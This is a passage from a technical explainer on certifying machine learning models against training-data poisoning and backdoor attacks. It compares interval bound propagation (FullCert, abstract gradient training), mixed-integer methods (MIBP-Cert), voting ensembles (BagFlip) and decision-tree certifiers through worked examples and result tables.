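(|m_A| + r_A) × r_B + r_A × |m_B|.

Rump's method is sound, but its intervals are sometimes slightly wider than the exact ones. For [0.9, 1.1] × [−0.55, −0.45], it gives [−0.605, −0.395], while the exact product is [−0.605, −0.405].

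The next step is the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct label. For classification, each output z first becomes a probability, e^z divided by the sum of these terms over all classes. If there are two classes and both outputs range from 0 to 1, applying the interval rules directly gives the first class an upper limit of e/2, a probability of 136%. This limit is too high because the calculation uses the first output's upper limit in the numerator and its lower limit in the denominator. Lorenz and colleagues derived a formula that uses the same value in both places, which gives the correct range of 27% to 73%.

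The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It multiplies the layers' derivatives, which are now all ranges. ReLU's derivative is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so if the input's range includes zero, the derivative's range is [0, 1] and the calculation must allow for the unit being on or off.

Ordinary training then subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small step size λ, from each weight. FullCert does the same with ranges:

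new lower limit = old lower limit − λ × upper limit of the gradient,

new upper limit = old upper limit − λ × lower limit of the gradient.

When training ends, each weight has a final range. To certify a prediction, FullCert runs a forward pass with these ranges and compares the output ranges of the classes. If the winning class has an output between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other class can exceed 1.1, the prediction is safe. If another class could reach 1.3, FullCert can't certify the prediction. For a backdoor attack, the test input also becomes a box, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

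### A model with one weight

A small example shows how the ranges develop. The model predicts wx from a single feature x, and its loss is ½(wx − y)². The training set has one example, with y = 1 and a recorded x of 1. The attacker may change x to any value between 0.9 and 1.1. The weight w starts at 0.5, and the step size is 0.1.

The gradient is x(wx − y). Interval arithmetic builds it up in stages:

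- wx lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
- wx − 1 lies between −0.55 and −0.45.
- x(wx − 1) lies between −0.605 and −0.405.

Subtracting a tenth of this from 0.5 gives a new weight between 0.5405 and 0.5605. The true range is much narrower because x has the same value both times it appears. The gradient is 0.5x² − x, which equals −0.495 at both ends of the range for x and −0.5 in the middle. The new weight is therefore actually between 0.5495 and 0.5500, so after a single step the computed range is 40 times as wide as the true range.

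| Training steps | Computed range of w | Width | True range of w | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5405 to 0.5605 | 0.020 | 0.5495 to 0.5500 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.5750 to 0.6170 | 0.042 | 0.5930 to 0.5952 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 0.671 to 0.989 | 0.318 | 0.796 to 0.849 | 0.052 |
| 20 | 0.309 to 1.534 | 1.225 | 0.878 to 0.998 | 0.120 |

With more training, the true weight approaches 1/x, which lies between 0.909 and 1.111 depending on the attacker's choice, but the computed range keeps widening. After 24 steps it includes negative weights, so it no longer determines whether the prediction for a positive x is positive or negative.

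### Why the ranges keep growing

Subtracting one range from another adds their radii. If r is the radius of a weight's range, each update therefore gives

new r = old r + λ × radius of the gradient's range.

No term in this formula can be negative, so a range can never shrink. In real training, ranges often do shrink. Without an attack, the one-weight model would reach w = 1 from any nearby starting point, because the further a weight is above 1, the larger its downward correction. The interval rules don't capture this because they treat the weight and its gradient as unrelated.

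The bounds therefore depend on how the update is written. For the one-weight model, w − 0.1x(wx − 1) is the same as w(1 − 0.1x²) + 0.1x, where w appears only once. After one step, interval arithmetic on the second version gives a range twice as wide as on the first, but after many steps the range settles at about 0.74 to 1.36 instead of growing forever. The updates of a real network cannot be rearranged this simply.

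Lorenz and colleagues analysed when training on ranges can still approach a solution, in a simplified case where the loss has a single lowest point, the gradients are bounded and the step size decreases over time. A perfect certifier would track exactly the reachable weights. Its training would converge whenever ordinary training converges on every dataset the attacker could produce, so if a real certifier fails to converge under that condition, the cause must be its over-approximation of the reachable weights.

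For real certifiers they adapted a standard proof that follows the squared distance between the current weight w and the best weight w*. Writing g for the gradient, one update changes this distance by

−2λ(w − w*)g + λ²g².

The second term stays small if the steps are small. The first term should be negative, and in ordinary training it is, because the gradient g is positive when w is above the best weight w* and negative when w is below it, so (w − w*)g is positive in both cases. When w and w* are known only as ranges, this argument works only until the two ranges meet. After that, w − w* could have either sign, so the proof can no longer show that training makes progress.

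The one-weight model reaches this point at step 9, when its upper limit passes 0.909. Its lower limit rises at every step through step 9, then falls from step 10 onward while the upper limit keeps rising.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that fewer steps and smaller steps should both help. The case for fewer steps is well founded, but the benefit of smaller steps is less certain. In the one-weight model, a hundred steps of 0.01 do about as much training as ten steps of 0.1, and they give a range about 0.34 wide, compared with 0.32 for the ten larger steps. On Two-Moons with ε = 0.01, certified accuracy was 71% for step sizes of 0.01 and 0.1, 75% for 1, and 72% for 10. The larger steps did slightly better, perhaps because they reached a good model sooner, but these differences are smaller than the usual variation between runs.

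### FullCert on Two-Moons

The convergence analysis helps explain why FullCert did so much worse on Two-Moons when ε was large. In Lorenz and colleagues' experiments with two-layer networks and 1,000 training points, average certified accuracy fell from 83.9% at ε = 0.0001 to 36.7% at ε = 0.1, where training failed to converge from some starting weights. A model that ignored its training data and always chose the same class would have a certified accuracy of about 50% if the classes are balanced, so the average certificate at ε = 0.1 has little value.

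Network size had no consistent effect. At ε = 0.01, certified accuracy rose from 71.5% with 10 units per layer to 79.0% with 30, then dropped to 63.0% with 40. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that a larger network fits the data better but also adds over-approximation, which eventually outweighs the gain. This is plausible, but we can't confirm it from these results because the standard deviation at this ε is 11.2 points.

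In another experiment, networks were first trained on 100 points that the attacker could not change, until they reached different levels of accuracy, and then trained further with FullCert. The more accurate a network was when FullCert training began, the higher its final certified accuracy. Networks without this initial training reached 75% when the attacker could move every coordinate of both the training and the test points by 0.001. Training first on a trusted sample reduces the number of steps in which the ranges grow.

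Training for 100 passes through the data took 7.6 seconds with FullCert and 0.5 seconds with ordinary software. Part of the slowdown comes from FullCert's less optimized code. In principle, computing two limits instead of one number multiplies the work by a constant factor.

### Limiting the number of poisoned examples

FullCert assumes that the attacker can change every example. *Abstract gradient training*, the method proposed in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, also covers an attacker who can change only n of them. Like FullCert, it propagates bounds through the forward pass, gradients and updates, but it combines the gradients differently.

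Networks usually train on one batch of examples at a time, using the batch's average gradient. For each example and each weight, abstract gradient training computes two ranges for the gradient. The first keeps the example as recorded, so it reflects only the uncertainty that earlier poisoning left in the weights. The second also allows the attacker to change the example. The difference between their upper limits is the most that poisoning the example could add to the upper limit. To bound the average from above, the method sums the upper limits of the first range across the batch, adds the n largest differences, and divides by the batch size. To bound it from below, the method sums the lower limits, subtracts the n largest differences between lower limits, and divides by the batch size.

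Suppose a batch has five examples, and poisoning each one could raise its gradient for one weight by 0.02, 0.05, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, respectively. If the attacker can change two examples, the upper limit of the average gradient rises by (0.05 + 0.04)/5 = 0.018, compared with 0.030 if the attacker can change all five.

This is sound, but it overestimates the attacker in two ways. The method chooses the n worst examples separately for each weight, even though the n worst for one weight are usually not the n worst for another. It also allows n changes in every batch, although the attacker may have only n for the whole dataset. The certificate still holds for n changes in total, since all of them could fall in the same batch.

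*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to relax the second assumption when the attacker doesn't know the order of the data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and the owner divides the data at random into ten batches, which stay the same throughout training. A batch then contains ten poisoned examples on average, and the chance that any batch contains more than 20 is below 1%. The owner can certify against 20 changes per batch instead of 100, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

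Larger batches also help, because n changed examples then have less influence on the average. The 2024 paper confirms this with a network that predicts a number from a table of household electricity use. Wider or deeper networks gave looser guarantees, and a higher learning rate made the network learn faster but also made the ranges widen faster. Lorenz and colleagues found almost no effect of batch size on Two-Moons, where certified accuracy stayed between 70.5% and 72.5% for batches of 50 to 1,000. The two findings are consistent because in FullCert every example may be poisoned, so a larger batch adds no clean examples to dilute the attack.

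Changes to labels can be much more damaging than small changes to features. On a half-circle dataset similar to Two-Moons, allowing five wrong labels per batch left about as large an area uncertified as allowing small shifts in 200 examples. A label in a two-class problem can only flip between 0 and 1, so its range is as wide as possible. When the network predicts a quantity instead of a class, a label can shift slightly. A feature's range then does more harm than a label's range of the same width, because it passes through both the forward and the backward pass, while the label enters only the backward pass.

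### Straight lines instead of ranges

Abstract gradient training also uses linear bounds to reduce some of the over-approximation inside the network. These bounds limit each unit's output from below and above with two linear functions of the input, which preserve the connection between quantities that depend on the same input.

For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x + 1) between 1 and 2 and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, so it bounds ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) between 0 and 2. Linear functions of x represent the two terms as x + 1 and x, so their difference is exactly 1.

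The technique comes from CROWN, a test-time method that assumes known weights. During training the weights are ranges, and if a range includes both positive and negative values, the weight's sign can't determine whether to use the upper or the lower line. The method then falls back on a fixed limit, so linear bounds are not always better than plain intervals. On the electricity data, linear bounds gave narrower weight ranges for deeper networks, but plain intervals could do better for wide networks with few layers. The experiments therefore use both and keep the tighter limit each time.

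The backward pass uses only intervals. Linear bounds on the function that turns outputs into probabilities can be far looser than the trivial bounds of 0 and 1. This affects multi-class problems most, and the 2024 paper reports weaker guarantees for them than for binary classification or regression.

Training with intervals alone should need at most four times the computation of ordinary training, and in practice it usually took less than twice as long. Linear bounds need more computation than intervals. Doubling the number of units in each layer roughly quadruples the work for intervals but multiplies it by eight for linear bounds.

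The 2024 paper also ran attacks on the electricity model to see how loose the final ranges are. The attacks shifted the features of 2,000 examples in each batch by up to 0.02 and tried to push chosen weights as far as possible. The poisoned weights stayed close to the clean ones, well inside the computed ranges. This suggests that the ranges are considerably wider than necessary, although a better attack might have moved the weights further.

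### Examples the attacker can change without limit

If the attacker can replace an example with anything, bound propagation may have no range to start from. In the one-weight model, setting x to 100 produces a gradient of 100 × (50 − 1) = 4,900. In a batch of 100 examples, this one example would still move the weight by about 4.9 in a single step. Setting x to 1,000 would move it by about 500, and the movement grows without limit as x increases.

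Abstract gradient training limits each training example's influence with *gradient clipping*. The owner chooses a limit κ and clips every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. Replacing one example can then change each entry of its gradient by at most 2κ. With κ = 1, a batch of 100 and a step size of 0.1, the replacement shifts each weight by at most 0.002 in a single step, whatever the attacker inserts.

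For n replaced examples in a batch of b, the upper limit of the average gradient is

(sum of the b − n largest upper limits + n × κ) / b.

This corresponds to replacing the n examples that have the smallest gradients with n examples that have the largest gradient that clipping allows. The lower limit uses −κ in the same way.

This formula does not use the attacker's feature values, so a row with a temperature of 400 degrees counts the same as a row with the wrong blood group, as in bagging. The clean rows keep their recorded values and need no ranges, so features can be real-valued, binned or categorical as long as the network can take them as numbers. As with bagging, the owner must not rescale columns with statistics from the full table. Certifying against a backdoor attack still requires a range for each feature of the test input that the attacker can change.

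Certifying against unlimited changes requires clipping, so in that case the method leaves the learning algorithm unmodified, as the paper describes it, only if the owner already trains with clipping. The certificate applies to the clipped model, which may be less accurate than an unclipped one. A smaller κ gives narrower ranges but also discards more of the information in the clean examples' gradients. Many developers already clip gradients to protect privacy, though they usually limit the length of the whole gradient instead of each entry.

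The owner can avoid clipping by limiting the data. If the owner rejects every temperature outside 30 to 45 degrees before training, the temperature in a replaced row must lie within that range. The guarantee then depends on the features again, and wide limits lead to wide ranges for the weights.

### Tighter limits through optimization

In their 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues also describe training as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimization problem in which some variables can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. A solver searches all allowed datasets at once for the largest and smallest final value of each weight. For the one-weight model, it would find the true range after two steps, 0.5930 to 0.5952, because the program treats x as the same variable everywhere it appears.

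Integer variables represent whether each ReLU unit is on or off and whether the attacker has poisoned each example. Each poisoning variable has the same value for every weight and every batch, so the attacker can't poison an example for some weights or batches and not others, as the interval version unrealistically allows.

Solving such problems exactly can take very long, so the paper proposes several compromises. The solver can let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values and replace each product with straight-line limits, which makes the problem much easier but widens the resulting ranges. It can also work on a few training steps at a time, such as computing the ranges after step 10 from those after step 7. MIBP-Cert, the later method from the FullCert team, solves a separate problem for each step.

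The 2026 paper on exact certification by Sosnin and colleagues puts the predictions on the test data into the same problem, so it needs no intermediate weight ranges. For a linear model trained on 100 points in two half circles, the solver found the worst possible attack within an hour when the attacker could change up to five labels. With six or more, it ran out of time, but the bound it had reached was still a valid certificate.

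Earlier bound-propagation methods had a certified accuracy of 0% in all of the paper's experiments. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the datasets, since one poisoned example has more influence among 100 examples than among 10,000. Bound propagation can therefore fail on problems small enough to solve exactly.

### Certificates from very wide networks

Another deterministic method certifies a network without following its training steps. As a network's layers become wider, its training comes closer to a simpler process that depends only on how similar the examples are to each other, as measured by a formula called the *neural tangent kernel*. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch et al., 2024) uses this kernel to treat a network as a support vector machine, a classical model trained by solving a single optimization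 problem. The certificate comes from that problem, so no ranges build up from one training step to the next.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) applies the same idea to attackers who change only labels. Its certificates are sound and complete. These attacks leave the features unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether the features are real-valued.

The kernel method's weakness is that the kernel is equivalent to a real network only if the network's layers are infinitely wide. A network of ordinary width may behave differently. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, the method's guarantees are deterministic only under this assumption, and the original version handles fewer kinds of attack. Bound propagation works with the actual network but gives looser limits.

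### Conditions on the guarantee

Computers round numbers, so a computed lower limit may be slightly too high. A rigorous program would round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. FullCert relies on PyTorch, a standard machine learning library that doesn't do this, so its proof strictly applies to the mathematical method and not to the program. Lorenz and colleagues consider the effect of rounding negligible in practice, and many test-time certifiers have the same limitation.

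The guarantees hold only for fixed starting weights and a fixed order of the examples, so a poisoned row must replace the original row in the same batch. If an attacker inserts a row at the top of the file, every later row moves down by one, the batches change, and the certificate may no longer apply. If the owner retrains with a different random seed, they also have to recompute the certificate.

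The attacker must also have no influence on settings such as the step size or the number of training steps. In practice, developers often try several settings and keep the one that works best. If they choose using data that may be poisoned, the attacker could affect the result in a way the proof doesn't cover. Sosnin and colleagues note that the method could relax these assumptions, for example by starting from a range of initial weights, but the calculation would take longer and the final ranges would be wider.

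The limit on model size is harder to overcome. Each additional layer multiplies ranges by ranges again, and the bounds tend to loosen exponentially with depth. Most of the networks in these experiments have only a few layers. For larger networks, the 2024 paper assumes that an earlier round of training used trusted data and certifies only the retraining of the last layers.

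## What can be certified on tables that mix numeric and categorical columns?

Lorenz and colleagues say that FullCert can handle discretized features, but their MIBP-Cert paper marks it as unable to handle categorical features, which, unlike bins, have no order. FullCert's bounds are still sound for a categorical column such as blood group, but they are looser than necessary because they also allow for rows that cannot exist.

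### Categories in a box

A neural network takes numeric inputs, so the owner usually one-hot codes a categorical column, replacing it with a column of zeros and ones for each category. With three categories, every row contains (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) in these columns. Suppose a unit in the first layer gives them the weights 2, −1 and −1. The category then adds 2 to the unit's total if the row belongs to the first category and −1 otherwise.

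If the attacker can choose the category, FullCert has to let each of the three columns range from 0 to 1. The box [0, 1]³ gives a contribution between −2 and 2. The lower limit comes from (0, 1, 1), a row that belongs to two categories at once. The box also contains (0, 0, 0), which belongs to none, and fractions such as (0.5, 0.2, 0.9). The bound is sound because the box contains the three valid rows, but it is a third wider than the range from −1 to 2 that those rows produce.

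The surplus grows with the number of categories. If ten categories have weights that alternate between 1 and −1, the true contribution is always 1 or −1, while the box gives −5 to 5. If all ten weights are 1, the category doesn't affect the result, yet the box gives 0 to 10.

Numbering the blood groups A, B, AB and O from 0 to 3 instead would not solve the problem, because a row that could be A or O would need a range that also includes B and AB.

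None of this matters if the attacker can change only the numeric columns. The categorical columns then keep their recorded zeros and ones, which interval arithmetic treats as exact numbers. A table with unreliable temperature readings and reliable blood groups is therefore no harder for FullCert than a purely numeric one.

### One optimization problem for each training step

MIBP-Cert excludes the impossible rows by describing each training step as a *mixed-integer bilinear program*, a mixed-integer program in which pairs of variables may also be multiplied. The program includes these products because the network multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain inputs. For a categorical column, the program requires each one-hot value to be 0 or 1 and their sum to be 1, which leaves only the valid categories. A temperature in the same row can take any value in a range, such as 38.1 to 38.3.

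MIBP-Cert encodes each whole training step, from the forward pass to the weight update, as one optimization program. A solver finds the smallest and largest value that each weight can have after the step, so for a network with 102 weights, the solver runs 204 times per step. MIBP-Cert keeps only these ranges and starts the next step from them.

Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the gain with a small network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both recorded as 1, and the attacker may move each anywhere between 0 and 2. One hidden unit applies ReLU to x₁ + x₂, the other applies it to x₁ − x₂, and the output is the second unit minus the first. Interval arithmetic puts the first unit between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so the output lies between −4 and 2. An output of 2 would require the inputs to add up to 0 and differ by 2, which is impossible within their ranges. The program uses the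 same x₁ and x₂ in both units and finds the exact range, −4 to 0.

The difference affects the gradient because the network trains with the hinge loss, which for this example falls linearly until the output reaches 1 and is zero from there on. Interval arithmetic has to allow for outputs above 1, where the gradient is zero. The exact program rules them out, so the slope of the loss is known. The weight ranges after this first step happen to be the same with both methods, because both inputs may be zero.

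Over many steps, including the update itself in the program helps more, because it means MIBP-Cert's ranges can shrink, unlike FullCert's. In the one-weight model from the previous section, interval arithmetic gave a range of 0.309 to 1.534 after 20 steps. Solving each step exactly gives 0.878 to 0.998, which matches the true range to three decimal places. With further training, the range settles at 0.909 to 1.111, exactly the values an attacker could reach.

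MIBP-Cert loses more information between steps when a model has several weights, because it keeps a separate range for each weight and not the relationships between them. For example, a row whose blood group is unknown can update the first-layer weights of only one blood group in a given step, but after that step MIBP-Cert must allow for the possibility that all four sets of weights changed.

The program can also describe attackers that the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits cannot, such as those who can only raise values or only change rows of one class. It can limit the number of changed rows too, though Lorenz and colleagues claim this only for training that uses the whole dataset in every step.

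To certify a prediction, MIBP-Cert uses a solver to find the smallest possible difference between the winning output and each of the others. FullCert instead compares the ranges of the outputs, which can overlap even when the winning output is always the largest.

### Results on numeric tables

Lorenz and colleagues ran tests with real-valued features on Two-Moons and two standard tabular datasets. Iris has four measurements for each of 150 flowers, and Breast Cancer Wisconsin has 30 for each tumour. The attacker can shift every training value by up to ε. The last two columns give certified accuracy.

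| Dataset | ε | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Two-Moons | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris, two species | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| Iris, two species | 0.2 | 76% | 92% |
| Iris, two species | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Iris, three species | 0.01 | 68% | 72% |
| Iris, three species | 0.02 | 64% | 68% |
| Breast Cancer | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast Cancer | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

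On Two-Moons with ε = 0.01, MIBP-Cert also beats the 69.0% mentioned earlier for abstract gradient training. Exact steps make no difference on this dataset when the shifts are tiny, because interval arithmetic then adds little excess width to the bounds, but they help as the shifts grow.

The Iris test sets have only 25 flowers, so each four-point gain with three species amounts to one flower. On Two-Moons, the FullCert figures come from the earlier paper, which used 1,000 training points, while MIBP-Cert used 100. The 51% on Breast Cancer is a weak guarantee, since about 63% of the tumours in the dataset are benign and a model that always predicted "benign" would do better.

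Lorenz and colleagues also conclude that MIBP-Cert trains much more stably than FullCert, based on standard deviations between runs of 0.06 and 11.20 respectively at ε = 0.01. These figures may be in different units. With 200 test points, the accuracy of every run is a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, so a standard deviation of 0.06 points would require almost all runs to give the same result. If 0.06 is a fraction, it means 6 points, and MIBP-Cert would still be more stable at this ε, but not by a factor of nearly 200.

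On Iris, the shifts apply to standardized measurements, so a shift of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. The certificates don't cover changes an attacker could cause in the means and standard deviations.

### A survey with missing and flattering answers

The categorical test used the National Poll on Healthy Aging, a survey of 714 American adults over 50. The model uses 14 categorical features, such as physical health, employment and sleep problems, to predict which of three classes describes how often a person visits doctors. Lorenz and colleagues tried three assumptions about errors in the training data.

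| Assumption about the training data | Predictions certified | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All answers are accurate | 100% | 56.3% |
| A missing answer on mental health could be any valid answer | 98.6% | 56.3% |
| A missing answer to any question could be any valid answer | 95.8% | 53.5% |
| People may have rated their mental health one step too high | 91.5% | 50.7% |

Under the last assumption, if someone reported level 4, the true answer may be 4 or 3, so the program requires exactly one of those two columns to be 1. An ℓ0 limit would also allow level 1, and a box would allow both columns to be 1 at once.

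This error could affect almost every row, so bagging could certify practically nothing. Feature partition aggregation, which trains each model on different columns, could still give a certificate, because errors in one original column can change at most one vote.

The paper defines certified accuracy in two ways and doesn't reconcile them. For Two-Moons, it is the share of all test points that the method certifies with the correct class. For the survey, the stated definition is the share of *certified* predictions that are correct, but the survey's figures fit the first definition. The test set was a tenth of the 714 people, or 71, and 56.3%, 53.5% and 50.7% correspond to 40, 38 and 36 of them. Under the second definition, the last figure would be a share of the 65 people with certified predictions, and no whole number out of 65 gives 50.7%.

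Lorenz and colleagues write that optimistic answers can alter the remaining 8.5% of predictions. The experiment shows only that they might, since MIBP-Cert can fail to certify a safe prediction. The high certification rates also need some caution, because a model that mostly ignores its inputs and predicts the most common class is easy to certify, and the paper doesn't say how often that class occurs.

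MIBP-Cert can combine real-valued and categorical columns in one program, but none of these experiments uses a table with both. Two-Moons, Iris and Breast Cancer are entirely numeric, and the survey is entirely categorical.

### The cost of exact steps

FullCert took 0.014 seconds for one pass through the Two-Moons data. MIBP-Cert took an average of 19 seconds at ε = 0.0001, more than 1,000 times as long, and larger shifts took longer. Larger networks also took longer. At ε = 0.01, the first pass took 1.24 seconds with layers of 10 units and 27.7 seconds with layers of 30.

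Most of the difficulty comes from the yes-or-no variables. Each training example needs one for every ReLU unit and roughly one for every class. With 20 units, two classes and 100 examples per batch, there are about 2,200 of these variables, so the solver could in theory have to examine 2²²⁰⁰ combinations.

Modern solvers rule out nearly all of these early. In the first two training steps with batches of 100, the solver explored 116 branches at ε = 0.01 and 174,552 at ε = 0.1. With batches of 10, it explored 4 and 36, respectively. MIBP-Cert is therefore practical for small networks and tables with a few hundred rows, but Lorenz and colleagues haven't shown that it works on much larger ones.

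### Voting on malware tables

BagFlip handles much larger tables. On EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training files, Zhang and colleagues trained each network on a subsample of 300 files. They also tested bagging with subsamples of 280, to match the accuracy of BagFlip with ρ = 0.95. The table gives certified accuracy in percent when the attacker may change one feature in each poisoned file.

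| Poisoned share | Bagging, k = 300 | Bagging, k = 280 | BagFlip, ρ = 0.95 | BagFlip, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.65 | 79.06 | 79.17 | 78.18 |
| 0.07% | 75.11 | 75.32 | 75.93 | 69.40 |
| 0.13% | 66.01 | 70.19 | 69.30 | 62.11 |
| 0.20% | 0 | 14.74 | 57.36 | 41.21 |
| 0.27% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.89 |
| 0.33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.70 |

At a poisoned share of 0.20%, or 1,200 files, random flips raised certified accuracy from 14.74% to 57.36%. At lower shares they made little difference. When the attacker could change poisoned examples without limit, flips did not help on MNIST. On EMBER they still helped at 0.20%, where BagFlip certified 30.36% and the better version of bagging 14.74%, but at 0.15% bagging was ahead by 68.45% to 62.04%. Zhang and colleagues credit the noise for BagFlip's lead at the higher share but don't explain why it helps on this dataset.

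The certified shares are smaller than on MNIST mainly because each model is trained on more examples. With 300 files per subsample, half of all subsamples contain a poisoned file once the poisoned share reaches 0.23%. For Contagio, the smaller malware dataset, Zhang and colleagues used only 30 files per subsample, which raises that figure to 2.28%. They also trained random forests instead of neural networks on this dataset. FullCert and MIBP-Cert could not certify these models because both methods follow gradient updates, which random forests don't use.

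BagFlip certified some predictions against backdoor attacks on Contagio, but its certificates on EMBER were almost worthless, possibly because flipping features means that a very large majority of votes must agree. If BagFlip flips 5% of a test file's features and the attacker may change one feature, at least 97.4% of the votes must agree before it can certify anything, even with clean training data. The ensemble classifies only about 79% of files correctly, so majorities that large are probably rare.

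BagFlip's proof assumes that every column has the same number of possible values, but a mixed table may combine a yes-or-no column with blood groups and ten temperature bins. The owner could treat every column as if it had ten values, even though some would never occur in the data. The proof would still be valid, but the bound would be weaker for the yes-or-no columns. In the earlier example with one changed feature of the test input, the bound fell from 0.80 with two values to 0.40 with four.

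### Predicting electricity use

The voting certificates described so far apply only to classification. Bound propagation can also certify numeric predictions, because it produces a range for the output. If a household's true electricity use is 2.0 units and the certified range for the prediction is 1.8 to 2.3, the squared error can be at most 0.09 for any attack within the limit.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* applies abstract gradient training to household electricity data. The certificate is an upper limit on the mean squared error over the whole test set. Adding up the largest possible error for each row gives a sound but loose limit, because the weights that maximize the error for one row may not maximize it for another.

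The main test used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, trained on batches of 10,000 rows. The attacker could shift every feature by up to 0.01 in 100 rows per batch. Other tests allowed larger shifts, altered labels or more poisoned rows, up to the whole batch. The limit on the error loosened steadily as the attacker became stronger.

The method sets separate limits for features and labels, and the affected rows need not be the same. The owner of an energy table can therefore ask what happens if 100 rows have faulty sensor readings and 50 others have wrong meter totals. Gradient clipping still works as described earlier if some rows of a mixed table may be entirely false.

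### Decision trees

A decision tree avoids both one-hot boxes and bins. It classifies a row with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the temperature is at most 38 or whether the blood group is A. It uses numeric values only by comparing them with thresholds, so changing a temperature from 39 to 400 degrees doesn't change the result of the test at 38.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) certifies trees against an attacker who may have added up to n training rows. Its tool, Antidote, has to show that the prediction would stay the same if any n or fewer rows were removed. Antidote stores all these possible datasets as a pair, the full set of rows and n, and works mainly with counts.

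The Antidote example has 13 points with one numeric feature, seven white and six black. The best single question is whether the feature is at most 10. Nine points satisfy it, seven of them white, so the tree predicts white for a new point at 5. If up to two of the 13 points may be false, training on every dataset that could remain after removing them would take 92 trees. Antidote avoids this by calculating that the white share among points up to 10 lies between 5/7, if both false points are white, and 1, if both are black, so white is the majority in every case.

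Even this calculation can produce impossible values if it treats related numbers as unrelated. The number of white points lies between 5 and 7 and the total between 7 and 9, so plain interval division gives a lower limit of 5/9. That limit is impossible because removing two white points also reduces the total from 9 to 7. Antidote's more careful rule gives 5/7.

Removing rows can also change which question is best. Antidote calculates a range for the quality of each possible question and keeps every question that could be the best. It then follows the test input through each of them, without building the rest of the tree. When the answers lead to different groups of rows, it merges the groups and raises the number of possibly false rows to cover the difference. This keeps the proof sound but makes it more conservative.

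A real-valued column can split a finite dataset in only finitely many ways. In the example, thresholds of 4 and 5 split the 13 points in the same way, so only one threshold per gap between neighbouring values matters for splitting the data. The threshold's exact position can still affect which side a new input falls on. Suppose a learner puts the threshold midway between readings of 37.4 and 38.6, at 38.0. If the 37.4 reading is false and the next lower one is 37.0, the threshold should have been 37.8, which would put a patient at 37.9 on the other side.

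A symbolic threshold solves this problem by representing every value between 37.0 and 38.6. Each patient outside that range takes the same branch whichever value is used, and the certifier follows both branches for patients inside it. Bin edges calculated from poisoned data can invalidate BagFlip's certificate, but the certifier for trees tracks their learned thresholds.

Drews and colleagues proved in 90 seconds that a decision tree would still classify one image of a handwritten 7 correctly if up to 192 training images, about 1.5% of the training set, were false. Checking this by brute force would mean training around 10⁴³² trees. The result covers only this one favourable image, so it is not a certified accuracy.

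*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extends the method to missing rows and wrong labels. The owner can combine these errors with false rows and restrict each to a particular group. An edited row counts as one false row and one missing row, so the combination also covers attackers who replace rows.

The paper's running example is a small mixed table with a categorical column for race and a numeric test score. The tree predicts that applicants with a score above 3 should be hired, because four of the five such applicants in the data were. Suppose one Black applicant may have been wrongly rejected. Correcting that label could raise the share of hired applicants in this group from 0.8 to 1. The best question for splitting the data stays the same, and the whole range is above one half, so the method certifies the decision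 to hire a Black applicant with a score of 7.

A missing row is harder because its score could be any real number, which makes the number of possible datasets infinite. Once the tree has chosen its question, though, only the counts matter. If a group has |T| rows, c of them hired, and up to m rows may be missing, the share hired lies between

c/(|T| + m) and (c + m)/(|T| + m).

For the five applicants above, one missing row gives a range from 4/6 to 5/6. The formula does not use the missing applicant's exact score, but to certify the prediction, the method must still check every question that could become the best one after adding the row.

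These certificates are deterministic and apply to a single readable tree, but like bagging certificates, they only cover changes to a limited number of rows. Neither paper covers a small error in every temperature. Meyer and colleagues also found that, on some datasets from fairness research, the share of certified predictions differed between demographic groups. An overall certification rate can therefore hide a group whose predictions are certified much less often.

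## What can be certified on images?

Pixel values are discretized, but most software treats them as real-valued, so BagFlip and FullCert can both work with images. Unlike FullCert, BagFlip needs the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file reduced to a few.

BagFlip's ℓ0 limit suits attacks that add a small, visible patch, while FullCert's ℓ∞ limit suits attacks that add a faint pattern over the whole image.

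An ℓ∞ limit still holds after resizing if each new pixel is an average of old ones, because if every old pixel changes by at most ε, their average does too. An ℓ0 limit may not hold, because one changed pixel can affect several pixels of an enlarged image. The owner then has to count the changed pixels after resizing.

### One-pixel triggers and larger patches

Zhang and colleagues tested BagFlip against backdoor attackers who could change one feature in each poisoned training image and one in the test image. On MNIST, BagFlip with 20% of the pixels flipped gave useful certificates, but it certified far fewer images than it did against trigger-less attacks that poisoned the same share of the training set. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, certified accuracy was zero even when no training images were poisoned and the attacker could change only one colour value in the test image.

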